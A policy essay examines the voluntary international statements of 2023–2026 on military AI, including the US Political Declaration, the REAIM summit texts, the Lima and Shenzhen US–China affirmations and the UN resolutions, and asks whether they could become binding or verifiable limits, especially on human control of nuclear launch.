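# Voluntary international statements on military AI and their prospects of becoming verifiable limits

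## What was declared in 2023 and 2024, and what a formal limit would add

Between February 2023 and November 2024, governments made several public statements about how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States led the drafting of one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Two more came out of summits in The Hague and Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The last and shortest came from Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. All of these are voluntary commitments that create no new obligations under international law and no means for governments to inspect one another.

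The diplomacy began with a narrower subject, autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions there require consensus, which has been rare. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, the United States and some others opposed one, and the Geneva group had not even agreed on what a "lethal autonomous weapons system" is. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. The voluntary statements developed alongside these talks, and Washington promoted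 its own as a different approach, offering guidance on careful use instead of new prohibitions.

### The Political Declaration

Most of the Political Declaration started out as Pentagon policy. The US Defense Department published an AI strategy in 2018 and adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO followed with a similar list in 2021, and in January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons. On 16 February 2023, the State Department unveiled a draft of the Declaration at the summit in The Hague, in effect inviting other governments to adopt the American rules. At first, no other government publicly signed it (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*).

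American diplomats then negotiated a revised text, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is an early paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on that text by two US defence officials. Shawn Steene, unlike Chris Jenks, helped to develop the Declaration, and both wrote openly to promote it.

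The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that the endorsing states believe armed forces should adopt. The measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of the applications with the gravest consequences, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The states also agree to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, but they do not rule out any weapon or use.

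The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a phrase that Steene and Jenks stress covers more than autonomous weapons. It includes payroll and promotion software, the processing of surveillance data, and decision support systems, which advise people, for example by proposing targets, but do not act themselves. A future limit written only for autonomous weapons would not cover decision support systems.

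The November text also omits the first draft's clause on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on, orders and carries out nuclear use. Under that clause, states were to keep humans in control of every action critical to such a decision. Depp attributes its removal to non-nuclear states, many of which were unwilling to agree to rules for handling nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise them. In the February wording, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states were also to discuss applying the same practices to their exports of military AI. The November text does not mention exports, a smaller loss that drew little comment.

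### The REAIM documents

The Dutch government organised the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host. The summit closed on the day the United States announced its Declaration, so the summit's Call to Action is easy to confuse with it, but they are separate texts with different supporters. In *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, and announced a Global Commission to study how to define and govern military AI.

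The summit's outcome, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), runs to 25 points. In most of them the signatories recognise, note or welcome something. The text makes mild requests of governments, asking them to develop national strategies and principles for responsible military AI and to share good practice and lessons learnt. Sources differ on how many governments joined at the launch. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, spoke of more than 60 countries in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), while the note in the *American Journal of International Law* gives the number as 57. China and the United States joined, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not, and the hosts had not invited Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* described the text as "modest"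 and reported complaints from human rights experts that it left out concerns such as AI-guided drones.

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. More than 90 states attended the ministerial meeting and 61 supported its "declarative document", the Blueprint for Action, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). China did not support it, according to *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, Reuters, 2024).

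The Blueprint, which the REAIM (2024) summit addressed to companies, universities and civil society as well as to states, has more substance than its predecessor. Its supporters accept that humans remain responsible for what military AI does and that people should stay appropriately involved in its use, including through judgement and control over the use of force. They also encourage confidence-building measures, which are arms-control steps such as notifications, visits and hotlines that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. The Blueprint also repeats, almost word for word, the nuclear clause that was dropped from the Political Declaration. The Seoul text adds a phrase preserving "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably made the clause easier to accept for the kind of state that had resisted it a year earlier.

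Spain hosted a third summit in A Coruña in 2026. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the resulting document, which builds on the first two summits. Its recommendations open with the view that it is time to put the principles from those summits into practice.

### The Lima affirmation

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They signed no joint text, and each government issued its own summary of the meeting. In the American summary, the White House (2024) wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is a single sentence in a paragraph on AI, between a passage about AI safety and a promise to develop military AI prudently.

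The Chinese accounts match it closely. In the formal Chinese readout, set beside the American one in the newsletter Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stress" the need for human control. A day later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "affirmed", as Washington had, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The difference in verbs seems unimportant. It matters more that both governments put the commitment on record in their own names, since neither can later dismiss it as the other side's interpretation.

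In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (Sullivan, 2024), Biden's national security adviser described the Lima affirmation modestly. He told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement together before, that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to a machine, and that a basic principle was "a good place to start". He classed the affirmation as nuclear risk reduction, which he said covers practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry the commitment forward, he answered, "No, obviously not."

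One reporter asked why China had accepted in November what it had declined in Seoul in September. Sullivan referred the question to Beijing. Part of the answer may lie in the wording. "Human control" generally means that a person, not a machine, makes a decision or can stop it, but the two texts apply the phrase to different things. The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the REAIM Blueprint covers much more, "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. Suppose that software reads the early-warning sensors, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and a president then gives the order. A human has controlled the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but it is far less clear that humans have controlled everything critical to informing it.

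The same difficulty arises with conventional weapons. People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to approve its recommendations without thinking. This habit is known as automation bias, and the endorsers of the Political Declaration promise to train their personnel against it. An officer who approves every target on a screen within seconds is formally in control, but critics would say that this is not real control. None of the three sets of statements contains a test that would settle the question.

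### What "non-binding" means

The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, took up non-binding agreements in 2023, and in June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition. Fife (2026) explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that the definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effect under international law. The test is what the participants intended. A statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Without one, lawyers have to weigh all the other evidence case by case, including the circumstances of adoption and how the participants behaved afterwards. The title alone is not enough, and in a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International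 Court of Justice did not treat the label "memorandum of understanding" as decisive.

The Political Declaration contains no express disclaimer, so its status rests on signs of the second kind, of which it has many. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advises American negotiators who want to avoid legal obligation to write "should" instead of "shall", to avoid the word "parties", and to leave out any provision for entry into force. The Declaration fits this advice almost throughout. It does say that the endorsing states "will" implement the measures, a word the office recommends against because it can confuse readers about intention. But the title includes the word "political", and American officials have repeatedly said that the text creates no new obligations, so there is little doubt that it is not legally binding.

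The Lima affirmation may fall outside the Commission's definition, even though Sullivan called it an agreement, because two separate press summaries are not obviously an "agreement made in writing". Mathias Forteau, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, wants to confine the work to documents that contain commitments. Since recognising a risk is hardly a commitment, much of the Call to Action might fall outside the definition as well.

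A state that violates a treaty commits a legal wrong, for which other states can demand reparation and sometimes take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. If a state breaks its promises under the Political Declaration, the others have weaker responses, such as protesting, shaming it or ending cooperation. Still, Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, cautioned against assuming that such agreements produce no legal effect. They can, for example, serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. Existing law also applies whatever the new text contains, so an army that uses AI to attack civilians violates the law of armed conflict whether or not its government endorsed anything in The Hague.

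Governments that intend to keep a commitment may still choose a non-binding form, usually for flexibility. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, found that states saw flexibility and informality as the core value of these agreements and asked the Commission not to regulate it away. Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that features that make a promise more credible, such as legal form and monitoring, improve compliance by making violations more damaging to the violator. But violations still happen, and each one causes the parties a greater joint loss than it would under a looser arrangement. Governments that expect to need flexibility will therefore sometimes prefer a promise they can break with less serious consequences.

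Two further reasons for using a voluntary text are particular to military AI. Such a text implies that existing law is adequate and needs only careful application, a position that suits the United States. It also lets governments sign together while they disagree about a treaty. The Political Declaration is expressly without prejudice to discussions elsewhere, so a state that wants a ban on autonomous weapons could endorse it and still argue for the ban in Geneva.

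### Binding is one thing, verifiable another

A treaty would not by itself solve the problem of trust. A rule is binding if it creates an obligation under international law, and it is verifiable if states can find out, with useful confidence, whether others are complying. A rule can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and arms control has examples of each.

| | Agreed means of checking | No agreed means of checking |
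|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): international inspectors visit chemical plants and former weapons sites | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): a complete ban with no inspectorate |
| Not legally binding | Stockholm Document (1986): European and North American states open large military exercises to inspection | The Political Declaration, the REAIM documents and the Lima affirmation |

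The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a formal limit without verification. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years. The legal obligation was clear, but no mechanism existed to detect the breach.

Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, describes monitoring as ranging from extensive and intrusive systems down to self-reporting, which he calls often unreliable. The Political Declaration is at the bottom of this range because its endorsers promise to release information about themselves, and each decides what is appropriate to release.

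Verification requires a formal limit, which is a written rule that defines prohibited conduct precisely enough for others to identify a breach. The Lima sentence states a principle, which the two governments could turn into a formal limit by writing down, for example, that no automated system may transmit a nuclear launch order, or that two officers must authenticate every such order by hand. Such a limit could still be voluntary, and it could be impossible to verify, since neither government is likely to show the other its launch software. But it would make a definite accusation possible. If an intelligence service or a defector revealed an automated launch channel, both sides would know that a promise had been broken and could not dispute it by arguing about what "control" means.

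### Four views and where they part

There are roughly four views on what the voluntary statements are good for. Some people see them as early steps toward firmer rules; Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". Others would start with human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm; Depp, whose first concern is to bring more states into the Declaration, also calls consensus on nuclear controls a priority. Campaigners for a treaty think voluntary texts divert effort from the only thing that would constrain anyone. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Others think the rules should stay voluntary, because the technology is changing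 quickly and the law of armed conflict already covers what matters.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but a good part of it turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer. Is the wording specific enough to show when a state has broken a commitment? Could outsiders check whether a state was complying? Have the states that endorsed these texts kept to them? Do voluntary statements, on military AI or anything else, ever lead to binding or verified limits? Each view depends on different answers. Those who see voluntary statements as a step towards formal limits need the answer to the last question to be yes. A campaigner for a treaty can concede that governments have kept their word so far, on the ground that the statements required so little of them. The second question is harder for the campaigner, because an AI treaty that nobody can check may end up binding but unverified,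 like the Biological Weapons Convention.

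## The case for building limits step by step from voluntary statements

Defenders of the voluntary statements mostly concede that the texts restrict very little, but argue that stronger limits should follow. Steene and Jenks present the Political Declaration as the "beginning of a process" that will lead to strong international norms. The Dutch, South Korean and Spanish governments have hosted the three REAIM summits with much the same expectation. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), has advised all three hosts and shares their approach.

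No government has published a complete route from these statements to a verifiable limit, but the texts and their defenders' comments suggest one. States would first agree on terms. They would then write the principles into their own military rules and legal reviews, publish how they do so, and get used to visiting and questioning one another. Finally, they would make narrower promises that others can check.

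One reason not to start with a limit is that the major military powers would have to accept it. *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, reports that states with strong armed forces and advanced AI are cautious about new law or oppose it outright, having seen how well AI works on the battlefield. A ban that only the other states joined would not cover most of the relevant weapons. Preparatory steps may also change what the military powers want. An army that already reviews and tests its AI systems gives up little by promising to do so, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same. Even if no limit follows, the early steps can be worth the effort, provided they do not displace something better, because a properly tested weapon is less likely to hit the wrong target.

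### The steps and the commitments behind them

Besides its ten measures, the Declaration lists six things that the endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures; make their commitment public and release appropriate information on implementation; support other efforts toward responsible and lawful use; keep talking among themselves; promote, refine and add to the measures; and engage other countries. The *Pathways to Action*, which the REAIM summit in A Coruña produced in February 2026, has more practical detail but looser wording. Its supporters "invite all stakeholders", including states, to take the listed steps, which makes the steps closer to options than to promises.

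A limit needs terms that both sides define in the same way, and governments do not yet have them. Two navies might both claim "human oversight" of their missiles when one means that an officer approves each target and the other means that an officer can cancel a strike. Steene and Jenks define AI broadly, so that it includes any machine able to do work for which people would normally need their own intelligence. This definition works for general advice on good practice but is far too broad for a prohibition. Paragraph 22 of the Pathways comes closer to what a limit would require because it invites the development of "shared understandings" of particular AI functions and capabilities.

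The Declaration is firmer on national policy. Its endorsers promise to implement measures including legal reviews, in which government lawyers decide before a weapon enters service whether forces could use it lawfully. The Pathways recommend such reviews for AI-enabled weapons, along with audit trails, incident reporting, testing for defined uses, and a senior official to coordinate the work. Similarly, Pentagon rules already require senior officials to review autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding.

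This work is routine, but a later limit would depend on it. If a ministry has recorded that it approved a drone only for attacking radar sites at sea, an investigator can later establish that a crew misused it over a town. Without such records, even the government may not know whether it has kept its commitments.

The ministry does not have to release any of these records. Steene and Jenks explain that when the Declaration's endorsers call for auditable development, they mean auditable by their own defence personnel. Outsiders would get only the "appropriate information" that the endorsers promised to release. Paragraph 23(a) of the Pathways suggests that this could include national policies, oversight arrangements, and the methods that states use for legal reviews and risk assessments, where national security allows. A state could follow this advice by explaining how its lawyers review drones,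 without disclosing what they concluded about any particular drone. That would be weak evidence of compliance, but it would let governments compare their rules, and a state that later weakened a published rule could expect questions.

The Declaration includes a promise of continued discussion between states, and Steene and Jenks expected the endorsers to begin sharing lessons in early 2024. The publicity for a later side event at the United Nations lists expert-level exchanges, shared best practices and capacity-building. Paragraph 23 of the Pathways goes further by listing voluntary confidence-building measures, with weaker verbs for the more demanding ones. The list begins with "sharing" information, then moves to "encouraging" joint seminars and table-top exercises, "exploring opportunities for" visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and "considering" arrangements for crisis communication.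 The drafters seem to have been realistic about how far states would go.

Crisis communication and visits serve different purposes. If a software fault sends an uncrewed patrol boat into a neighbour's waters, a direct line lets the boat's owner explain before the neighbour fires, even if the neighbour knows nothing about the software. Visits matter more for verification. Officers who have shown foreign colleagues around a test range have learnt what they can reveal without giving away secrets, and negotiators need that knowledge to design an inspection. Europe offers a partial precedent, since the inspections agreed in Stockholm in 1986 followed a decade of looser notifications and voluntary invitations to observers.

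The last step of this route, in which states would make narrower commitments that others can check, has the least support. The Pathways contain no such commitments. In the Declaration, the endorsers promise only to refine the measures or "establish additional measures that the endorsing States find appropriate". A group of states could use that clause to agree, for example, to announce every test of armed uncrewed boats in a busy strait and to keep an operator able to recall each boat. Neighbours could check the announcements by watching the strait, but they could not check the recall function as easily.

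But no state has to use the clause. According to Just Security, the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration, so the clause has also lost the obvious state to convene the others. Steene and Jenks expected the process to yield norms of responsible behaviour, a more modest aim than verified limits. Anyone who quotes their phrase "first step" in support of such limits is adding that goal themselves.

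### From REAIM to the United Nations

With Washington no longer leading the Declaration's supporters, the process needs another forum. The Netherlands and South Korea had already begun to prepare one at the United Nations by sponsoring the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, 79/239, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, about three months after the Seoul summit. In the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution reflects two ideas from REAIM: it covers all military AI, including decision support systems, and it applies to development as well as battlefield use.

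The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to gather views from states and others. His report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, A/80/78), came out in June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe it as the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. The report summarises what states submitted "without prejudice to their individual positions", and no government had to agree with another's views.

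Dutch diplomats wanted to use the report to get states talking directly. *UNGA 1C80*, the Government of the Netherlands' statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, proposed a three-day exchange of views in 2026 as a "shared baseline". The Assembly agreed in resolution 80/58 of December 2025, with the United States and Russia voting against. The mandate, quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, opened the meeting to all member and observer states, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. It required only one written result, a "factual summary" for the committee. Moving to the UN brought Russia into the discussion, and China voted for the resolution after declining to support the Seoul Blueprint.

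### What the Geneva exchanges concluded

Governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for thirteen sessions on topics including definitions, nuclear weapons, cyber operations and unintended escalation. Proposals for new rules got a single hour, according to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. The three, who work for human rights organisations, also complained that delegates had paid little attention to human rights law or to the companies that supply the systems. In the hour on new rules, UNIDIR's Giacomo Persi Paoli urged states to build on the frameworks they already have for AI in general. This could shorten the search for common terms, but drafters would have to adapt the material, because the European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

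The participants reached no consensus on measures. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that their suggestions ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Participants broadly agreed that further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to consider over the following months what the General Assembly might do next.

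Just Security's account of the same three days is more hopeful. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member state can join. Several thought the group should focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. This is decent evidence for the step-by-step view, because it suggests that demand for the kind of measure in paragraph 23 extends well beyond the states that endorsed the Pathways.

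China supported a new UN process. Russia called REAIM "destructive" but said it could accept a dialogue if decisions required consensus and all the big powers took part. It proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a decision and where American objections had already prevented formal work that year. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make both Russia and the United States more willing to engage, since each could block an outcome it disliked. Such a rule may be necessary to get them to take part, but the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons also require consensus and have yet to produce a limit.

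On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution with the support of 171 states, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published on the South Korean government's website. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This gives continued talks a somewhat firmer basis, but a dialogue is still not a negotiation of limits. Many states had wanted to see what the CCW conference on autonomous weapons would decide in November before committing to a new process. That conference also agreed to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

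The United States is less disengaged from the UN's work than its empty seat in Geneva suggested. During the exchanges, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent platform for research and discussion. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre's director, Robin Geiss, later said it had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States. Funding a research centre does not commit Washington to any rule, but a government that wanted nothing to come of the subject would be unlikely to do it.

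### Whether another document helps

Three REAIM summits have produced three documents, and Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore doubt that a fourth would achieve much. When they wrote RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), soon after the A Coruña summit, fewer states had endorsed the Pathways than either earlier text, and neither the United States nor China had done so. *The Uncertain Future* also found that the Pathways included only two of the five core recommendations in the final report of REAIM's own Global Commission. They left out a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Harjani and Liu want future summits to work on concrete ways to implement guardrails.

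The Seoul Blueprint included a nuclear clause, but the A Coruña text dropped it. This damages the step-by-step case more than the low number of endorsements does, because the clause should have become more precise if voluntary texts become firmer over time. States can go backwards in this process as easily as forwards, and they don't have to explain why.

Supporters can reply that the Pathways are far more practical than the Call to Action. A defence ministry that reads the Pathways learns what kind of official to appoint, what records to keep and what it might show to others. Harjani and Liu ask for implementation, so a text about it seems a reasonable place to begin.

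UNIDIR also points to the work between summits, especially the regional consultations of 2024 and 2025, which it credits with making an international debate relevant to national policy. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) compiles the results of the 2025 round, including existing national policies and states' views on procurement, incident response and crisis management. UNIDIR is hardly a neutral judge of REAIM, because it advises the process, and South Korea and Spain funded Afina's study. Even so, Geiss told the summit that REAIM was at "an inflection point", and UNIDIR has called for future efforts to fit with the growing UN processes.

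A division of labour between the UN and REAIM looks workable. The UN can include Russia and China and give the exchange of information a permanent place, while REAIM can bring in companies and act without Russian consent. Kenya has also removed one of Harjani and Liu's doubts by announcing in Geneva that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. If governments arrive there with little more than a new draft, the criticism from Singapore will have been right. They would have a much better answer if, by then, two of them had compared their methods of legal review or one had let foreign officers visit a test centre, both of which paragraph 23 already invites them to do.

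## The case for starting with human control over nuclear launch

The route through REAIM and the United Nations involves well over a hundred governments and every military use of AI. Supporters of a narrower approach want the first limit on military AI to cover the decision to launch nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be irreversible. They would ask a handful of governments, starting with the United States and China, to promise that a human will always make that decision, and would leave drones, targeting software and other uses for later.

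One reason to start with nuclear launch is the scale of harm a mistake could cause. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such. If the sensors had been linked automatically to the missiles, nobody would have had the chance to question the alarm before a launch.

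A rule that only people may decide on nuclear use should also be easier to negotiate than a cap on missiles. A cap makes each side give up something it wants, so negotiators have to trade one sacrifice against another. Leaders give up much less under this rule, because handing the decision to software would take away their power over the most important choice they have in office. Even rivals who trust each other very little can both want it. The rule also avoids some of the disputes over definitions that slow broader talks, because it applies whether the software is a modern neural network or a set of fixed instructions from the 1970s.

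### National promises before Lima

The United States made this promise on its own before asking China to make it too. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its public statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain's defence ministry promised the same year to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons however it used AI. France then joined the other two in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only these three, Russia and China as nuclear powers. The three Western governments presented human control as a policy they had long followed.

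American law contains a weaker version. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This policy statement creates no offence and withholds no money. A bill that Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by barring federal funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

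In October 2024, three weeks before the Lima meeting, the Biden administration issued a framework for the use of AI in national security whose prohibited uses included removing the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. This was much closer to a formal limit than anything the two presidents affirmed in Lima, but it bound only American agencies, and a later president could withdraw it without congressional approval.

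### How China came to agree

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested in a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association that all five NPT nuclear powers promise to keep a human in the loop for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, that November. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides announced no agreement.

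Earlier that month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments, but neither did so. In July, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to support the REAIM Blueprint, which contained a nuclear clause. Two months later, Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. According to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), this was the first time China had made such a statement.

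China's reasons for doing so then can only be inferred. The Lima sentence was worded more narrowly, and it came from a meeting of two presidents, so China did not have to sign a text that American allies had drafted. The two governments had also done some of the preparation. In its summary of the meeting, the White House presented the AI passage as building on their earlier dialogue and their support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN. None of this required China to reopen the arms control talks it had suspended.

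Sullivan's defence of the agreement fits the narrow approach well. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* quotes him presenting it as evidence that the two countries could manage risk in vital areas while they competed. He called it a "straightforward proposition" and a "good place to start", leaving the difficult questions for later, when the two governments would already have agreed on something.

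### The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

The first clear follow-up came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list of what the two presidents settled. The seventh item is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The same item provides for a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

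The list does not repeat the Lima affirmation, and it mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. Xi did say in his opening remarks in Washington that he wanted the development of AI to be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That is an aspiration for AI as a whole, and it adds little to a promise about launch orders.

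The September measures are confidence-building measures. A channel for AI incidents could prevent a misreading in a nuclear crisis, but Xinhua's list does not define an incident, and a channel does not limit what either country can do with AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very hard for them to take "aggressive action together". This is a stronger objection to ambitious agreements than to narrow ones.

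Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on the military use of AI, which the administration prefers to call "SI", for "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks, which described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

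Suppose a general orders an offensive using a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, vehicle by vehicle. The last of Bessent's versions permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first appears to forbid it because the drones are making military decisions with no human involved. The United States has opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons for years, so Trump is unlikely to have accepted the broader first version in passing.

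In all three versions, the Shenzhen claim covers more than the Lima sentence, because major military actions include much besides nuclear use. Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported. But the claim gives humans a smaller role. The presidents affirmed human "control" in Lima, while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who watches a screen while software runs an attack.

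The record of the Shenzhen agreement is also much thinner than that of the Lima affirmation, which both governments published in their own names. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Xi had used nearly the same phrase in September, before the supposed agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

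The bilateral commitment became broader and vaguer between 2024 and 2026, though supporters of the narrow approach would have wanted it to be more exact. They can still take some encouragement from Shenzhen. The Trump administration suspended work on the Political Declaration and stayed away from the UN exchanges in Geneva, yet a cabinet member counted an agreement with China on human involvement among the main achievements of the president's trip. He also insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, in a week when the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump as having no interest in worldwide rules. If Washington accepts any commitment on military AI in the next few years, a short one with Beijing seems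 the most likely.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have occasions to write a statement on human control over nuclear launch. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed in Shenzhen to map out an action plan for "strategic stability", their phrase for the relationship as a whole. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A useful statement could be as short as the Lima sentence, provided that both governments published it and it kept the words "control" and "nuclear".

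### A binding version

In *Responsible by Design* (2025), REAIM's Global Commission reached a similar view of where to begin, but it wanted a binding agreement on nuclear authorisation, which the A Coruña summit later left out of its text. The Commission's support matters because it had no nuclear policy of its own to defend, and its members singled out nuclear authorisation for a legal obligation after two years of work on military AI of every kind. A treaty would also be harder to abandon quietly than the Lima affirmation, which a new president can let lapse by not mentioning it. A state leaving a treaty would normally have to give notice, and other governments would ask why.

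But the states that would have to join a treaty share fewer interests than they first appear to. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, and the Senate has not approved a new nuclear arms control treaty since New START in 2010. That treaty, the last to cap the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. China may prefer to keep any commitment on AI separate from formal arms control, where the United States has long pressed it to discuss the size of its growing arsenal. A treaty between the United States and China alone would leave out Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other state.

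### Why the nuclear powers voted no

Other states have tried to take up the same principle. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an RSIS analysis by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, reports that 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

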